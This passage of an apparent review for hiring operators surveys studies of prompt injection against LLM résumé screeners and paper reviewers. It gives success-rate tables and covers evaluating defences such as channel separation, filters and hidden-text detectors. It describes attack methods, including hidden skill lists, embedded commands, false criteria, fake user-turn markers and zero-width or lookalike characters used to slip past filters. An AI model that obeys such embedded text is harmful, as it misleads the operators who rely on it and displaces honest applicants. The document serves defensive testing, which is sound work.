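One of the two output formats also required the model to report whether the résumé contained a manipulation attempt. For unprotected prompts, this requirement lowered the manipulation success rate from 52% to 34% when the résumé was in the user's message, but it did not help when it was in the system message.

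The warning in the best arrangement told the model that this particular candidate was trying to manipulate it, even when the résumé was clean. Akdemir and Levy expected this to cause problems, but the only downside they report is that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. They had not yet measured how their defences affected overall label quality. Their detailed results suggest that honest applicants lost credit for a few criteria. Over ten clean runs with gpt-4.1, the average number of zeros rose from about 138 with the résumé unprotected in the user's message to about 142 with the tags and warnings added, a difference of less than one percentage point.

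### The claim of full robustness

Akdemir and Levy conclude that a suitable model and prompt can achieve 100% robustness against the attacks they tested. The 100% figure depends on how large an effect had to be for them to count it.

Because the researchers made so many comparisons, they used the Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than Holm's method. They multiplied each *p*-value by 1,200 before comparing it with the usual 5% limit. An attack therefore had to reduce the share of zeros by more than about 10 percentage points to count as a success. With gpt-4.1-mini, for example, a fall from 25.8% to 15.7% counted as a failure, but a fall from 25.6% to 14.9% counted as a success.

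Smaller falls in the number of zeros can also be real effects of an attack. When gpt-4.1 labelled the same clean résumés ten times with the same unprotected prompt, the number of zeros ranged only from 136 to 142. In another arrangement, a threat to shut the model down cut the zeros from 137 to 96, but this too was counted as a failed attack. The overall success rates in the table are therefore probably too low. The researchers used a test that treats the labels from before and after the attack as unrelated, and a paired comparison of the same criteria would have been more sensitive.

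The texts also had a small effect under the best arrangement. With gpt-4.1 and the ordinary output format, all ten texts lowered the number of zeros, from an average of 141.5 to 130.8. If the texts made no difference, all ten would lower the number by chance about once in a thousand times. In the other output format, nine of the ten texts lowered it. The drop of about 11 zeros amounts to one criterion for every five applicants. The study had no harmless control text, so adding any text may have caused the drop. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the best prompts prevented large effects.

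The study also leaves out the most common form of cheating, which is simply a hidden list of skills. All ten texts were either commands or appeals combined with commands. The researchers inserted the texts directly into the résumé's content, so they did not test a parser. They did not apply a cut-off either, so the results do not show how many applicants would have gained an interview.

### Four kinds of attack on résumés

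Mu and colleagues tested attacks using hidden skills and experience, as well as commands and false criteria. They gave each model 150 pairs of real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles and asked for one of three verdicts: not a match, potential match or strong match. An attack succeeded if it raised the verdict by at least one level, so their success rates reflect how many candidates moved up. They tried every attack in four positions and averaged the results.

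| Model and setting | Released | Commands | Invented experience | Keywords | False criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | April 2025 | 23.3% | 32.8% | 14.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, not thinking | April 2025 | 32.5% | 46.2% | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 17.9% | 26.8% | 9.2% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | January 2025 | 29.9% | 38.0% | 18.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low reasoning | August 2025 | 16.2% | 21.3% | 8.5% | 74.1% |
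| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning | August 2025 | 11.9% | 28.7% | 7.3% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | August 2025 | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | August 2025 | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
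| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | August 2025 | 82.6% | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.5% |

False criteria were the most effective attack in nine of the twelve settings. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of each attack, because the text with the false criteria also specified the verdict, and the invented experience came with a line declaring the candidate a perfect match.

Hidden keywords were usually the weakest attack. They succeeded for 7% to 23% of candidates, excluding the two GPT-5 settings with minimal reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for operators, because hidden lists of skills were also the most common manipulation among the real résumés from hireEZ. Even these rates may be too high, because Mu and colleagues did not report how often rerunning the clean résumé raised the verdict. If that happened for a few per cent of candidates, it would account for much of a 7% success rate.

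The success rates also depend on how many candidates each model rated as strong matches before the attack, because those candidates cannot rise. On the 463 pairs for which the study reports clean verdicts, DeepSeek rated 34.1% of candidates as strong matches, so an attack could promote at most 65.9%. Gemini rated only 1.3% as strong. False criteria succeeded about equally often on the two models, at 52.9% for DeepSeek and 50.8% for Gemini. If the clean verdicts were similar in the attack test, however, the attack promoted about 80% of the candidates who could still rise with DeepSeek and only about half of them with Gemini. On the same assumption, the ceiling for Qwen3 8B without thinking was 81.0%, so the 81.2% in the table means that practically every candidate who could rise did.

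Mu and colleagues found that the end of the résumé was the most vulnerable position in four of their twelve settings, while fields such as the name or job title were the most vulnerable in six, so an operator should test both. These results do not support the claim in their discussion that the end is consistently the most effective position.

### The near-uniform results for GPT-5

Almost all attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini when the models used minimal reasoning. The success rate against GPT-5 stayed between 90.3% and 91.5% wherever the attack text was placed in the résumé. For GPT-5 Mini, even the choice of attack made little difference. In every other setting, the strongest attack succeeded at least twice as often as the weakest, so the lack of variation here needs an explanation.

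Ordinary variation between runs cannot be the cause, because it lowers verdicts about as often as it raises them and so could raise at most half.

A strict model, which rates few clean candidates as strong matches, would leave more room for attacks to succeed. These two models must have been strict. Attacks on GPT-5 could succeed 99.6% of the time only if it rated almost no clean candidate as a strong match. But strictness allows a 90% success rate without making it likely. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as strict, and hidden keywords succeeded with it only 8.3% of the time.

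A third possibility is a fault in the clean run. If the software wrongly recorded the lowest verdict for many clean résumés, perhaps because it could not read the answers, almost any later run would have looked like a successful attack, whatever the attack text or its position. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Mu and colleagues do not report clean verdicts for GPT-5 or a second clean run, either of which would have helped rule it out.

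They suggest instead that GPT-5's training may have caused the weakness. Older training taught models to refuse certain requests, but OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for helpful answers that are safe in themselves, and a favourable verdict on a résumé is harmless. Training alone cannot explain the results, however, because attacks on GPT-5 Mini at high reasoning succeeded only about 21% of the time. If the 90% figures are real, the amount of reasoning made most of the difference.

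Until someone repeats the test with a second clean run, I would treat these figures as a reason to test models at minimal reasoning, not as an estimate of how often attacks on them succeed.

### Candidates whom people had unanimously rejected

A higher verdict after an attack may be correct, since the model may have been too harsh to begin with. Mu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 19 pairs that all three human judges considered unsuitable. The models rated 5.3% of these as potential or strong matches without an attack. The figure rose to 42.2% under attack, averaged over all models, attacks and positions.

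This is the study's best evidence that manipulation gets clearly unsuitable people through, but 19 pairs are too few to represent 14 professional fields, and each pair accounts for 5.3 percentage points of the result.

The average also includes the doubtful GPT-5 results. The mean success rate across the twelve settings in the main test is 41%, or 31% without the two GPT-5 settings at minimal reasoning. The figure for the 19 rejected pairs would probably be lower without them too.

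### Manipulation in a ranking

Baxi and colleagues tested how manipulating a résumé changes its rank when a screener compares applicants with each other. In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, five had five years and five had ten. They added the sentence of praise or the command to one résumé and compared its rank with and without the addition.

The gains are easier to interpret alongside how far a candidate could have risen. In a pool of equals, the average candidate starts in place 5.5 and can gain 4.5 places by coming first. In a mixed pool, if the model normally ranks the more experienced candidates above the others, they start in third place on average and can gain 2 places, while the less experienced start in eighth and can gain 7.

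| Model | Candidate with the added text | Possible gain | Gain from praise | Gain from command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | One of ten equals | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| | More experienced, mixed pool | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| | Less experienced, mixed pool | 7 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | One of ten equals | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| | More experienced, mixed pool | 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
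| | Less experienced, mixed pool | 7 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation works best among equally qualified candidates. This is true of praise. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise produced nearly all of the possible gain when candidates were equally qualified, but less than half of it when the praised candidate had less experience than half the pool.

This is not true of commands. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the command produced more than 90% of the possible gain in every case, so it usually put the candidate at or near the top whatever their experience. Less experienced candidates gained the most places because they started lowest. Operators should not assume that strong applicants in the pool will protect them.

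Averages can also hide rare but large effects. In the pool of equals, praise improved a candidate's rank with GPT-4o-mini in only 7.4% of cases, yet the average gain over all cases was 0.64 places. When praise worked, it must therefore have moved the candidate up eight or nine places on average, almost from the bottom of the list to the top.

The benefit shrank as more candidates used the text, but part of this decline is simple arithmetic. If *k* candidates out of ten use a trick that works perfectly, they take the top *k* places, and their average gain is

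5.5 − (*k* + 1) / 2 = (10 − *k*) / 2.

That is a gain of 4.5 places for a single user, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and none for ten. The gain would therefore fall as the number of users rose, even if the model remained as easy to manipulate as before.

The decline reduces what cheats gain but does not protect honest applicants. When eight of ten candidates manipulate the ranking perfectly, on average they gain one place each and the two honest candidates drop four places each, to ninth and tenth. Baxi and colleagues measured how much candidates who used the text gained, but not how much the others lost. An operator that ranks applicants should measure both.

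### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

Researchers have tested manipulation of LLM reviewers more often, partly because some conferences publish rejected papers with their human scores. A reviewer's overall rating is much like a screener's score, so the results are useful to anyone who screens proposals or manuscripts.

Collu and colleagues first tried a widely reported hidden command, which barely changed GPT-4o's ratings. They later tested five prompts that authors had hidden in real preprints, using four different review requests and repeating each test ten times. They found no measurable effect.

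GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was already rating these papers about 8 out of 10, but that only partly explains why the real prompts didn't raise the ratings more. On 26 rejected papers that averaged 7.93 without any inserted text, one text written by the researchers raised the average to 9.79 and another raised it to 9.01. Since the ratings could still rise, the wording of the real prompts must also have limited their effect.

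The more effective of the two texts was an instruction to give the highest possible scores. It began with a marker that imitates the start of a user's turn, so that the model might treat the instruction as part of the reviewer's request. The researchers tested the marker in a different attack, which made the model put telltale characters in its review. On two papers, this attack succeeded at least 90% of the time with the marker and at most 5% without it. An operator that uses such markers to separate its instructions from the submission should check that applicants cannot insert their own.

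The same approach worked on OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On the two papers tested, the more effective text raised the average rating from 6.40 to 9.39. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating rose less, from 7.23 to at most 8.19. A third kind of text, meant to distract the model from reviewing at all, worked on GPT-4o every time but on Gemini in only 35% of attempts.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, got around the problem of high clean ratings by testing a text that condemned the paper and asked for low scores, as well as one that praised it and asked for high scores. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. The table shows the share of papers that received a rating on the accepting side of the scale, and how often each model gave a rating that is not on the scale.

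| Model | Released | No added text | Praise | Condemnation | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | August 2025 | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | August 2025 | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
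| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | January 2025 | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |

The condemnation cut Mistral Medium's acceptance rate from 99% to 0%, while the praise raised it by only one percentage point. Testing with praise alone would have made the model look almost immune. An operator whose screener already scores unaltered submissions highly can likewise insert condemnation to find out whether text in a submission can control the result.

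The three models at the bottom of the table seem to resist both texts, but they also failed to follow the rating scale in more than half of their reviews. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate. A model that resists an attack only because it also ignores the operator's instructions is useless for screening, so operators should check that a robust-looking model can do the job before crediting it with resistance.

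The paper's headline figure is up to 100% acceptance, but five of the ten models gave accepting scores to at least 89% of papers without any manipulation. Human reviewers gave accepting scores 43% of the time. Praise could raise the acceptance rate by more than ten percentage points only for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Two different results for the same model

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also tested GPT-5-mini in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, using 1,441 papers from two conferences. They found that the widely reported hidden command raised ratings only modestly and left the listed strengths and weaknesses largely unchanged, whereas Keuper's short text had raised the model's acceptance rate to 100%.

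The wording probably accounts for some of the difference. The widely reported command asks in general terms for a positive review, while Keuper's text asks for high scores. Zhu and colleagues also tried texts aimed at one part of the review, such as an instruction to award 10 out of 10 or to list only one weakness, and these biased the results substantially. Together with the findings of Collu and colleagues, this suggests that an attack works better when it names the output it is meant to change. Applicants usually do not know a screener's output format, but an operator that publishes its scoring scale makes such attacks easier to write.

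In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini gave 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers a score of at least 5.0 even without the hidden command. Human reviewers had given nearly all papers accepted for poster presentation at least that score. An attack could therefore change few decisions. This leniency did more damage than the hidden command could have, since a screener that passes 96% of the papers it should reject is of little use even without an attack.

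The wording of the review prompt strongly affected how lenient the model was. With no reference papers for comparison, the model gave 66% of papers an 8. That share fell to 50% when Zhu and colleagues supplied example papers for each score and asked the model to be critical, and to 7% when they told it to be a tough evaluator. Making a prompt stricter after testing therefore changes how much an attacker can gain, so an operator that does this should repeat the attacks.

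Results for GPT-4o mini also depended heavily on the set-up. Mu and colleagues found that commands raised the model's verdict for 12.6% of candidates. Baxi and colleagues found that a command improved a candidate's rank in 59.7% of cases in a pool of equally matched candidates. In the peer-review tests by Li and colleagues, a command raised the scores of about two-thirds of the papers that had room to improve. The studies used different commands, documents and definitions of success, so none of these figures measures the model's vulnerability in general.

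### Whether newer models and longer reasoning help

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice that an instruction comes from the applicant. In three comparisons by Mu and colleagues, each model resisted such instructions better when it reasoned more. The average attack success rate fell from 46% to 35% for Qwen3 8B, from 30% to 29% for GPT-OSS 120B and from 95% to 21% for GPT-5 Mini. The GPT-5 Mini result is the largest but the least certain, and the GPT-OSS difference is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

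Comparisons between different models are less encouraging, because reasoning models were not always more robust. In Indeed's test, the reasoning model o4-mini was the most robust, but o3-mini, also a reasoning model, did worse than the non-reasoning model gpt-4.1. Collu and colleagues found that o3 was, if anything, easier to manipulate than GPT-4o. They suggest that o3 processed the whole paper more closely, including the hidden text. o3 also gave lower ratings to papers without hidden text, which left more room for its ratings to rise.

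More reasoning costs more and takes longer, so an operator with thousands of applications has an incentive to reduce it. Given the GPT-5 Mini results, the operator should run its tests at the reasoning level it can afford to use for every applicant.

The evidence on newer models is also mixed. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 did far worse than GPT-4o mini, which is a year older. But the command that often worked on GPT-4o mini in Li and colleagues' tests rarely worked on GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. This is the best sign of progress in the published results, but it comes from testing one command in scientific papers, not hidden skills in a résumé.

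The résumé studies also don't cover the newest models. The most recent model tested by Akdemir and Levy, Mu and colleagues, or Baxi and colleagues is DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, and most of the others date from 2024 or the first eight months of 2025. An operator choosing a model in late 2026 can reuse their attacks and test designs, but will have to measure the attacks' success rates itself.

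## Fixing weaknesses without rejecting honest applicants

When a test finds a weakness, the operator can change the parser, the prompt or the model, or add a separate detector. Every fix misses some kinds of manipulation and can lower an honest applicant's score. If about 99 in 100 applicants hide nothing, wrongly penalising even a small share of them can do more harm than the manipulation did.

### What each defence changes

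| Defence | What it changes | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting only visible text | What the parser passes on | Anything a reader can see, including visible commands |
| Normalising characters | How the text is encoded | Commands and claims in ordinary characters |
| Filtering instruction-like wording | Which sentences reach the model | Reworded commands, hidden skills, praise |
| Channel separation | Where the applicant's text sits in the prompt | False evidence, which the model is meant to read |
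| Training the model to ignore foreign instructions | How the model reacts to commands | False evidence |
| Detecting and flagging | What staff know about the file | Anything, unless someone acts on the flag |

Extracting only visible text suits résumés best, because it removes hidden skills as well as hidden commands without having to recognise either. The parser can skip whatever a viewer would not display, or software can turn each page into an image and read the words from that. But a searchable scanned résumé usually stores its text in an invisible layer over the picture, so a parser that discards all invisible text would pass the model an empty page.

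Attackers can hide phrases from a filter by inserting zero-width characters or by replacing Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Normalising the text deletes the zero-width characters and changes the lookalikes to Latin letters. However, Persian and several Indian languages need some zero-width characters for correct spelling, and replacing Cyrillic letters would garble a Russian name. An operator that receives such text can normalise a copy for the filter and give the model the original.

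A filter detects and removes wording addressed to the screener. *InjecGuard* (2024) showed that some detectors learn to react to single words such as "ignore", even in harmless sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several newer detectors on harmless text containing one to three such words. Two raised no false alarms, but the worst flagged 10.6% of the texts with three. A security engineer whose résumé describes work on prompt injection could easily use more than three of these words.

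Barach implements channel separation by enclosing the résumé between two markers and telling the model never to follow instructions between them. The software first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't end the enclosed region early. The defence adds only about 220 characters to the prompt. Training a model to recognise the boundary could make separation more reliable, but many operators rent a model they can't train.

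None of these defences stops a visible false claim, such as an applicant listing SQL as a skill without knowing it. The operator could tell the model to credit a skill only when the résumé describes work that used it. That would make lying harder, but a liar could still invent a project, and an honest applicant with a brief résumé would lose credit. A work sample or an interview question is a better check. Baxi and colleagues suggest handling visible praise by relying less on free-form self-promotion and looking more closely at candidates near the cut-off.

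### Filters and channel separation in a simulation

Barach switched on each defence separately to measure how much it contributed. The benchmark has 72 attacked résumés, half with well-known commands and half with paraphrases, delivered in nine ways.

| Defences switched on | Attacks that still worked | Which ones, probably |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 (100%) | All |
| Wording filter | 44 (61.1%) | All 36 paraphrases, plus 8 known commands disguised with unusual characters |
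| Removal of hidden text | 24 (33.3%) | All attacks using the three delivery methods that leave the text visible |
| All three filters | 12 (16.7%) | The paraphrases among those 24 |
| Channel separation alone | 0 | None |
| All four defences | 0 | None |

Barach does not give the breakdown in the last column, but it follows from the make-up of the benchmark and matches every count. The 16.7% arises because half of the attacks are paraphrases and a third of the delivery methods leave the text visible, so a sixth of the attacks get past all the filters. Because this figure depends on the mix of attacks in the benchmark, it is not an estimate of how many real applicants would get past the filters. It would be higher if the benchmark had more visible paraphrases, and zero if it had only hidden text.

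The zero for channel separation is even weaker evidence about real models, because Barach used a simulated screener instead of an LLM. The simulation follows any command it recognises outside the markers and ignores every command inside them, so separation was bound to stop every attack, however it was worded. Barach acknowledges this and expects the markers to work only partly on a real model. Indeed's test supports that expectation, since tags without a warning barely reduced the success rate.

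The simulation supports the modest conclusion that separation is worth adding. Unlike a filter, separation doesn't have to recognise each attack, so it could still work against a command that nobody anticipated. It adds almost no overhead, but operators have to measure how well it works with their own model. It also does not stop hidden skills, which the benchmark does not include.

### When a defence makes the screener stricter

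Mu and colleagues tested two defences on a real model and measured how they affected candidates who had not attacked it. The first was a rule in the prompt telling the model to classify anyone trying to cheat as not a match. The second, which they call FIDS, was extra training. They inserted an unrelated instruction at a random point in each of 10,000 general conversations and trained the model to identify it. The training texts did not have to be résumés, so other operators could do the same without collecting applicants' data.

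The first four columns of figures show how often each attack raised a candidate's verdict. The last column shows how many unattacked candidates the model rated as a potential or strong match.

| Defence | Commands | Invented experience | Keywords | False criteria | Unattacked candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 41.1% | 16.3% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Prompt rule | 18.8% | 21.0% | 7.9% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
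| Training | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.3% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 9.1% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The training helped least against hidden keywords, as expected, because it teaches a model to notice instructions. The prompt rule had almost no effect on false criteria in the table, which probably describes Qwen3 8B, since the 46.2% acceptance rate matches the one that the study reports elsewhere for that model. With GPT-4o mini, the same rule cut the success of false criteria from 97.5% to 44.2%, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50.8% to 20.1%. An operator therefore can't assume that a rule will succeed or fail on one model because it did so on another.

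The two defences together reduced the average attack success rate from 42% to 16%, but they also lowered the acceptance rate for unattacked candidates by 19.4 percentage points. If 1,000 people applied and ten of them manipulated their résumés, in line with the rate at hireEZ, the defences would prevent two or three successful attacks, and about 190 fewer honest applicants would be accepted.

Mu and colleagues call this fall an increase in false rejections, which assumes that the undefended model's decisions to accept these people were correct. Nobody knows whether they were, since both the models and the human judges in the study often disagreed about the same candidates. Some of the 190 may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them corrected a mistake.

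An operator can check whether a fix causes false rejections by including test submissions whose quality it knows. A backend résumé that meets every requirement should pass, so if it starts to fail after a fix, the fix has caused a false rejection. The effect of a defence also depends on how the operator selects applicants. If it always interviews the top 20, a defence that lowers everyone's score equally harms nobody, and the operator only has to check whether the order of honest applicants changed. If it uses a fixed cut-off, the same defence rejects honest applicants whose scores drop below it.

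The design of both defences may partly explain the extra rejections. The prompt rule tells the model to reject suspected cheats rather than ignore the suspicious text, so a wrongly suspected candidate loses the match. The training, as described in the study, inserts an instruction into every example, which would give the model no practice at leaving clean documents alone. Neither explanation has been tested, but an operator could easily try a rule that tells the model to ignore such text, and could mix clean documents into the training set.

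### Detectors built for résumés

The two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built for hireEZ look for concealment instead of suspicious wording. Both now run in hireEZ's production systems.

The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, starts with rules that check each piece of text's size, its contrast with the background, and how much ink it would leave on the page. About 2% of résumés fail at least one rule. An LLM then reads only the suspicious excerpts and decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident.

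The second, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, gives a vision model the page images and the full extracted text, and prompts it to identify words that appear only in the text. Because it doesn't use rules like the first, it could catch a method of hiding text that those rules don't cover.

| | Hybrid Cascade Detector | Visual Discrepancy Analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of 62,029 résumés | 793 | 602 |
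| Estimated precision (share of flags that were correct) | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Typical false alarms | Decorative text, watermark fragments, odd headers and footers | Visible text that the model wrongly reports as hidden |

Judging by the precision figures, the first detector wrongly flagged about 110 people and the second about 44. An honest applicant's chance of a false flag was therefore roughly 1 in 550 with the first and 1 in 1,400 with the second. The second also timed out on some unusually long résumés, which the comparison leaves out, so it could do worse on difficult files.

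Both detectors flagged 517 résumés, and a manual check of 100 found no false alarms. Flags from only one detector were much weaker evidence. The first detector was correct in 60% of these cases and the second in 48%. But an operator that acted only when both agreed would miss about 29% of the manipulated résumés that at least one detector caught. A sensible compromise is to run the cheap detector on everything and the expensive one on whatever it flags, then prioritise the résumés that both flag. This would still miss the few cases that only the expensive detector catches.

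*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that also compares the page with the extracted text, but only where a passage resembles an instruction to an LLM. This saves work and keeps false alarms rare, at about 0.09% of documents. However, the tool's normal procedure would miss a hidden list of skills, which doesn't resemble an instruction.

### Why a rare problem produces many false alarms

General-purpose detectors of prompt injection do much worse on résumés. Zhang and colleagues tried three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. DataSentinel found 87 of the 100, a recall of 87%, which sounds good until one looks at its precision of 0.9%. The number of résumés it flagged must have been about

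87 / 0.009 ≈ 9,700,

of which some 9,600 were honest. It flagged nearly everyone. Since 1% of the résumés were manipulated but only 0.9% of the flagged ones were, a flag made manipulation slightly less likely than before.

DataSentinel would be useless here at any rate of cheating, but rarity causes trouble even for a reasonable detector. The following table keeps the recall at 87% and changes only the share of the 9,900 honest applicants who are wrongly flagged:

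| False alarm rate | Honest applicants flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 47% |
| 0.18% (about that of the Hybrid Cascade Detector) | 18 | 83% |

A detector that correctly clears 99% of honest applicants would therefore still flag more honest people than cheats. Before buying one, an operator should ask for the detector's false alarm rate on documents like those the operator receives, and use it to calculate how many wrong flags to expect at its own volume of applications.

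The other two general detectors instead missed nearly all the manipulated résumés. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five, with about five or six false alarms each. Both look for commands, but most of the hidden text was professional content that would be normal if visible. The researchers chose the 100 manipulated résumés from those that both hireEZ detectors had flagged, so the test can't show what those two detectors miss.

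### Attack the repaired screener

Rerunning the attacks that exposed a weakness shows whether a fix stops those attacks, but not whether a slightly modified attack would get around it. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, often give very different results.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included prompts that mark or restate the trusted instructions, models trained on known attacks, and separate detectors. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, although the researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

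Later work supports this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on one small model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. Frontier models have since become much harder to attack, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) found that a sufficiently capable AI attacker could still manipulate even the most robust of those it tested.

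Much of this research concerns AI agents that can take actions such as sending emails, and the attackers get many tries and detailed feedback, which few job applicants have. These success rates therefore don't predict how often applicants will succeed, but they show that withstanding a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security.

To retest a fix, the operator should tell the attack writer how it works and allow as many revisions as the threat model permits. The new attacks should aim at what the fix leaves open:

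- If the parser now drops hidden text, the tester tries text that a reader can see.
- If a filter removes commands, the tester rewords them as statements.
- If the prompt separates the résumé from the instructions, the tester uses false evidence.

The operator also has to run the clean copies through the repaired screener. Suppose a clean résumé scored 60 before the fix, and now scores 50 when clean and 58 when attacked. The attack still adds eight points, and the fix has only made the screener stricter. Comparing the attacked score with the old clean score would hide this. The operator should repeat the whole comparison after later changes, including model updates.

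### Check which honest applicants lose out

Testers can also use the paired test from the attack stage to measure harm to honest applicants. They run each unattacked submission through the old and new screeners, several times if the results vary, and count how many people each version passes.

A small overall loss can hide a much larger loss in one group. Suppose the test includes 300 suitable, honest applicants. After the fix, 12 who used to pass now fail, and three who used to fail now pass, so the net loss is nine people, or 3%. If nine of the 12 used the same two-column template, and only 30 people in the test used it, the fix has shut out 30% of the people who used that template.

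Many defences react to formatting. Barach warns that false alarms are unlikely to fall evenly across applicants, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates they have access to. The few false alarms Murray reports came from non-English characters and very small type. A detector with a tiny overall error rate could therefore still be unfair to people who write in a particular language.

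The test set should include files from common word processors, online résumé builders and job sites, as well as scans, converted documents and résumés in every language the operator accepts. It should also include résumés with unusual but legitimate content, such as the security engineer's. The operator can test whether formatting alone affects the result by putting the same words in different templates.

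Small tests can miss rare harms. Barach's detector raised no false alarms on 32 clean résumés, but by the calculation used earlier for zero successes, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. An operator that splits its submissions into ten groups has the same problem in each group. It should include more submissions for the groups it has most reason to worry about, and someone should review every person who fails only after the fix, even if there are too few for a statistical test.

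Data from live use need similar care. Zhang and colleagues report that in one of their collections the Hybrid Cascade Detector flagged 1.29% of résumés from Asia and 1.01% of those from North America. They did not measure its precision by region, so the gap could reflect more manipulation, more false alarms or both. They warn against using such differences to prejudge applicants.

### What to do with a flagged applicant

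An operator can reject a flagged applicant, have a person review the file, or ignore the hidden text and judge the rest. At the rates found at hireEZ, the Hybrid Cascade Detector would flag about 128 of every 10,000 résumés, and about 18 of those flags would be wrong.

Automatic rejection takes little effort and may discourage others from hiding text, but it is the harshest response to weak evidence. It would turn away the 18 honest applicants, along with anyone whose template contained text they didn't know about. Even someone who hid text deliberately may not have been trying to win the job unfairly. Murray found one CV that contained a hidden instruction to write a story about cartoon characters, which would disrupt the screening but not raise the applicant's score.

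Manual review avoids most of these mistakes and takes a manageable amount of time. At three minutes per file, 128 files take less than six and a half hours. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a review queue with the evidence attached, and both hireEZ detectors show the exact words that triggered the flag, so the reviewer can see whether the hidden text is a stray watermark, a list of skills or a command. But a flag may prejudice the reviewer against the candidate, so it is better for someone who has not seen it to judge the candidate's qualifications.

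If the operator judges only the visible text, nobody has to decide whether an applicant cheated. The operator can treat every application this way without disadvantaging an honest applicant who used an odd template, as long as the visible text comes through intact. But applicants who try to cheat face no penalty. This method also leaves visible commands in place, so a reviewer must remove them before the screener scores the file again.

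The best default is to score every applicant on the visible text and have a person review the flags separately. The operator should reject an applicant for dishonesty only after a person has confirmed the manipulation and the applicant has had a chance to explain it. The operator should also announce this rule in advance, because the penalty can't deter applicants who don't know about it.

The operator can also score flagged files with the hidden text included, using a copy of the system that makes no decisions. This shows whether the manipulation would have worked, which Barach considers more informative than counting the attempts the detector found. Suppose the backend applicant without SQL scores 66 with a hidden list of skills and 60 without it, and the cut-off is 65. The operator learns that the model is still vulnerable to hidden skills and that only the parser is protecting it. The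 applicant is rejected because the visible résumé scores 60, just as an honest applicant with that score would be.

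## Deciding whether to deploy and when to test again

Some attacks will probably still work some of the time after repairs. The operator should decide how often it can accept this before it sees any results. By the time they arrive, someone has usually paid for the screener and announced a launch date, and almost any number can then look acceptable.

### Setting limits in advance

The operator needs separate limits for attack success, false rejections and displaced applicants, because a combined score would hide the trade-offs between them. For example, a screener that rejects everybody has an attack success rate of zero, but it also rejects every qualified applicant.

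The limit on attack success can come from the number of undeserved passes that the operator would tolerate in a year:

undeserved passes = *N* × *a* × *b* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of applications a year, *a* is the share that contain manipulation, and *b* is the share of manipulated applications that would otherwise fall just below the cut-off. *s* is the net success rate of an attack on these borderline applications. The formula assumes that manipulation does not help applicants outside this borderline group.

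An employer with 10,000 applications a year might cautiously assume that 4% of them contain manipulation, about the highest rate consistent with the hireEZ data, and guess that a quarter of these come from borderline applicants. That makes 100 borderline attempts a year. If the employer would tolerate five undeserved passes a year, its limit for *s* is 5%.

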